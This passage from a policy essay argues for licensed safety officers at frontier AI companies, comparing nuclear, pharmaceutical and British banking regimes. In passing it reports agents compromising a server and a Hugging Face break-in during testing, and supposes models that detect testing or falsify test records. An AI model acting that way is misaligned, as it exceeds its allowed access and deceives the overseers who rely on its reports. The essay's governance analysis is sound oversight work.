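Illinois adds an annual independent third-party audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the most significant difference. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and pass a check for conflicts of interest. The company must show the auditor unredacted versions of its published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor assesses whether the company substantially complied with the law and, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, whether its internal controls are good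 enough.

These audits could catch a company that ignores its own framework. But the first aren't due until 2028, and annual audits are too infrequent to stop a training run that has just started.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Several companies have asked for stricter rules than these. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published rival plans eight days apart. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release. Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

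In November, Dario Amodei went further, proposing that companies assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, according to the extracts Lifland reprints. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with roughly an employee's access, and check whether its safety practices work as described. The government could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. This would work much like a company license, because a company could not go ahead over the government's objection. Amodei does not propose a license for individual developers.

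Lifland supports the power to block. Amodei wants it to follow a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary decisions, but Lifland thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature. He would still rather have the government make those judgments than the companies.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture. He argued that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while a company with $100 million would spend 20%.

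A revenue threshold like California's would protect the smaller company, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models too, especially ones that people can download and customize. A legislature therefore has to choose between burdening some startups and missing some dangerous models. Amodei's proposals are for frontier companies, so Sacks's objection is weaker if the law defines those companies narrowly.

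Amodei also takes two positions that a company trying to capture its regulator would probably oppose. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, reprints passages in which he says that states should be able to pass stricter laws in most areas and that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. This is some evidence of good faith, but rules can favor large companies regardless of what their writers intend.

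David Karpf criticized Amodei from the other direction. Amodei's first essay, in September, compared outside monitors at Anthropic to bank regulators. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) replied that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November plan addresses much of this criticism by asking for legislation. But Congress had passed none eleven weeks after the first essay, and the accord that the leading companies signed at the White House on September 29 was voluntary.

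### The people who run nuclear reactors

Only people licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may work the controls of an American nuclear power plant, apart from trainees under supervision. While a reactor is running, a licensed operator must be at its controls, and a senior operator, who holds a higher license, must be in the control room. Operators have the authority to shut the reactor down if they think it is unsafe. In an emergency, the crew may depart from the plant's license conditions to protect the public, but only if a senior operator approves.

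Candidates take a written exam and a practical test, usually on a simulator of the plant where they will work. The license lasts six years, covers only that plant, and ends if the operator leaves the company. Operators take a new practical test every year and a written one every two years, and they must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep the license active. The NRC can fine them or revoke their licenses, and a willful violation can be a crime.

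Sharma wants AI engineers to have a license they can take to any employer. The nuclear license is much narrower, and is probably a better model for dangerous AI work. An examiner could ask an AI developer how to stop a particular company's training run, which alarms its monitors raise, and who is on call at night. Those questions have definite answers, unlike many general questions about AI safety.

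Every American nuclear power plant has licensed operators, so nobody can compare accident records with and without them, but the failures are still informative. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. An indicator light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought it had closed. They believed the system had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The operators had licenses and full authority to act, but they misunderstood what was happening.

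Eight years later, the NRC found that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty. It fined more than 30 of them up to $1,000 each, but the fines alone probably changed little. The NRC also ordered the company to shut down the plant, which stayed closed for about two years while the company replaced managers and retrained staff. The NRC could order the shutdown because the company needed a license too.

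### The person who certifies each batch of medicine

In the European Union, a medicine manufacturer must always have at least one "qualified person" available. This person certifies that each batch complies with the law and the terms on which regulators approved the medicine, and the manufacturer can't put a batch on the market without that certificate. A qualified person can therefore stop a batch by declining to certify it, without having to persuade anyone.

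The directive that created the role requires a qualified person to have a university degree in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry or a related subject, and normally at least two years' experience with an authorized manufacturer. They record every certificate in a register, which must stay available to inspectors for at least five years. They may rely on colleagues for much of the checking, but they remain responsible for the certificate. If they neglect their duties, national authorities can start disciplinary proceedings and suspend them in the meantime. Other penalties vary by country.

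A qualified person checks the batch against a detailed standard that regulators have already approved, which is both the system's strength and its main limit. In 2018, European regulators recalled many blood pressure medicines containing valsartan because some of the ingredient contained NDMA, which probably causes cancer. One Chinese supplier had changed its manufacturing process in 2012, and qualified persons had certified affected batches for years because the standard tests did not cover NDMA.

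An AI officer would face this problem much more often. A drug factory makes the same product thousands of times, and regulators can add a test when they discover a new impurity. Each frontier model is new and may detect when it is being tested. An officer could certify that a company had run every required test and still approve a dangerous model.

### Senior managers in British finance

British regulators fined only one executive over the failure of the bank HBOS in the financial crisis. A parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame because nobody was clearly responsible for the decisions that went wrong, and because they could say they had not known. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks and similar firms in 2016 and later spread to most of the financial industry.

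A firm must get a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to certain jobs, such as chief executive, finance director or head of risk. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine the manager or ban them from such jobs, but only if it proves that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison for up to seven years.

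The case of Carlos Abarca shows how this works for a technical decision. He was chief information officer at TSB in 2018, when the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system and many customers lost access to them. Regulators found that Abarca had not done enough to check that the supplier running the new system was ready, and they fined him £81,620 in 2023. The bank had already paid £48.65 million, about 600 times as much. Abarca's fine came five years after the failure, and a regulator of frontier AI would have to act much faster.

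In an earlier case, Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticizing a colleague he had hired. Regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018, and the bank cut his bonus, but he kept his job. The regime covered him as a senior executive, which a license for engineers would not have done.

There is little evidence on whether Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime has made banks safer. In a survey that the Prudential Regulation Authority published in 2020, the great majority of firms reported that the regime had improved behavior, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that. The rules may also weaken over time. In July 2025, the British government said it wanted to cut the regime's burden by half.

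### A licensed officer for three decisions

An AI law could combine parts of all three systems. It could require every frontier developer to employ a licensed safety officer and at least one licensed deputy. The company would commit an offense if it started a large training run, used a new model internally, or released a model without the officer's signature. The officer would have to pass an exam on the company's own systems, as reactor operators do, and record each decision in a register that the government could inspect.

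| Decision | What the officer must see | When the officer must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | The security review, the monitoring plan and the previous model's test results | Staff could not detect serious misbehavior or stop the run quickly |
| Using a new model internally | Tests for dangerous abilities, and a list of every system the model can reach | Nobody has tested the model with the tools and permissions it will have |
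| Releasing a model | Tests of the safeguards, outside evaluators' findings and all known serious failures | The safeguards fail a required test |

The officer could see any document and question any employee. An officer could lose the license and go to prison for knowingly signing a false certificate, or be fined for signing carelessly. The company could not dismiss the officer without giving the regulator its reasons, and would have to pay the officer a fixed salary with no shares or launch bonuses.

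Suppose a company wants 2,000 employees to start using a newly trained model as a coding agent on Monday. On Friday, the officer sees that the testers tried the model only without internet access, which the agents will have, and refuses to sign. The chief executive can then postpone the launch, restrict the agents' internet access, or break the law by launching anyway. One refusal is enough under this rule, so no other employee has to take a risk. Ordinary developers could stop the launch only if nearly all of them refused to work on it.

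The internal decision may be the most important of the three. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful models can no longer be safely released. If the companies keep such models for their own use, an officer who could only block releases would have no authority over that use.

The Hugging Face break-in suggests that the list needs a fourth decision, restarting work after a serious security failure. Under that rule, a licensed officer would have had to sign off before OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7, after agents had compromised one of its servers. A careful officer would first have asked whether any other team had seen the agents do something similar, and the answer could have revealed the warning signs from May. The officer might then have kept the tests closed. The attack on Hugging Face began four days after they resumed.

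### How the officer could fail

The company would choose its own officer, so it would need only one agreeable person. If 200 people held the license and 190 of them were strict, a company could still look for one of the other ten. The regulator could interview each candidate, as British regulators can, and reject anyone with a record of careless approvals. It might also bar deputies from signing what the officer has refused until the regulator has looked at the case.

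Even a strict officer depends on what other people report. Staff who want a launch to go ahead could leave a bad result out of the summary, or run only the tests they expect the model to pass. The operators at Three Mile Island relied on a misleading indicator light, and Abarca relied on a supplier's assurances. An officer at an AI company would have thousands of pages of test records. Many would probably be summarized by AI, and a model might have falsified some. A legal right to see every document wouldn't help much if the officer had only two days to read them.

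The chief executive can also pressure the officer without giving an illegal order, for example by saying that a competitor is about to launch, that colleagues will lose their bonuses, or that the last officer was more reasonable. A fixed salary removes some of the temptation to give in, but the officer still works alongside those colleagues and may want another job in the industry. Outside evaluators of the kind Amodei proposes could help, because an officer would find it harder to sign a weak report if an evaluator working on site had read the same results, and easier to refuse if the evaluator agreed that the report was weak.

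Companies could also move dangerous work outside the defined steps. If a law applied only to runs above 10^26 operations, a company could avoid it by doing two runs of 6 × 10^25 and building the second on the first. SB 53 closes part of this gap by adding the computation a developer uses for later modifications to that of the original run. The start of internal use is harder to define because researchers try out unfinished versions of a model every day. The law would also have to count a test with real tools as internal use, since the Hugging Face break-in came out of a test, not ordinary work.

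The threat of losing a license improves only one of the four steps an officer must complete to stop a dangerous decision, and the company controls much of the rest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the officer gets the necessary information before 70% of dangerous decisions, recognizes the danger in 60% of those cases, refuses to sign in 70% of the cases they recognize, and keeps the refusal from being overridden 80% of the time. The officer then stops 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 24%, of the dangerous decisions. If an officer without a license to lose would refuse only 40% of the time, the figure falls to 13%. With the license, raising the chance of getting the information from 70% to 90% would lift the figure from 24% to 30%.

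The officer might also become a scapegoat. An executive who wanted to take a risk could appoint someone junior, give them too few staff, and point to their signature after an accident. The British regime guards against this by holding the chief executive responsible too. An AI law could do the same by requiring the chief executive to certify that the officer had enough time, staff and information, and by penalizing false statements.

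### Do personal licenses add anything to company duties?

A skeptic can argue that every useful part of the officer's job could be a duty on the company instead. The law could directly require the tests, the monitors and the limits on access, and punish the company if it left them out. If the government can also block a training run, a public official will read the same report as the officer, who is on the company's payroll. If officials lack the expertise to judge the report, the government could hire specialists, who would not be paid by anyone who profits from a launch. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts for a single national AI project, with authority from Congress to approve or refuse the training of new models and the expansion of their permissions.

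This argument is strong if the government has enough staff to check each decision quickly, but no government has yet shown that it does. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that most of what OpenAI's proposed system would need does not exist yet. Until it does, a regulator may learn about a risky experiment weeks later, if at all, while a licensed officer is at the company when the experiment happens.

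Supporters of personal licenses can also point out that shareholders pay a company's fines. An executive who expects a $100 million bonus from a launch may accept a good chance of a $1 million fine that somebody else will pay. A personal penalty gives the executive more reason to avoid that risk. It also makes it harder for executives to avoid learning about a problem, because their signature makes them responsible for asking. This was Parliament's main reason for naming individuals after the financial crisis, even though British banks already needed permission to operate.

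The second argument seems somewhat stronger, at least for the next few years. Regulators in nuclear power, medicine and banking kept both kinds of control, presumably because each covers a weakness in the other. At Peach Bottom, operators slept on duty even though each was licensed, and the plant was fixed only after an order to the company. At TSB, fining only the bank would not have settled who should have checked the supplier.

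Personal licenses, however, depend on company duties. A qualified person checks a batch of medicine against an approved specification, but an AI officer with no binding standard would be signing a personal opinion, and the company could find another officer with a different opinion. Company licenses don't depend on personal licenses in the same way, so a legislature that could pass only one should start with company licenses.

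Licensing every developer would add less safety and cost more than licensing a few key people. If five frontier companies each had four licensed officers, a regulator would have 20 people to examine, interview and inspect, and could test each of them on their own company's systems. With 10,000 licensed developers, it could do little more than set a general exam and wait for complaints. The broader license would, however, bind the people who write the reports that the officers read, and a company could not get around it by misleading one person. But a law could achieve much of this by making it an offense for any employee to give an officer false safety information.

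California could take a small step without creating a license. SB 53 already forbids companies from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not specify who in a company must vouch for its statements. An amendment could require a named executive to sign each framework, release report and summary of internal risks, and make that person liable for any statement they knew to be false. The executive would still have no power to stop a training run, but would have a reason to ask about it before signing.
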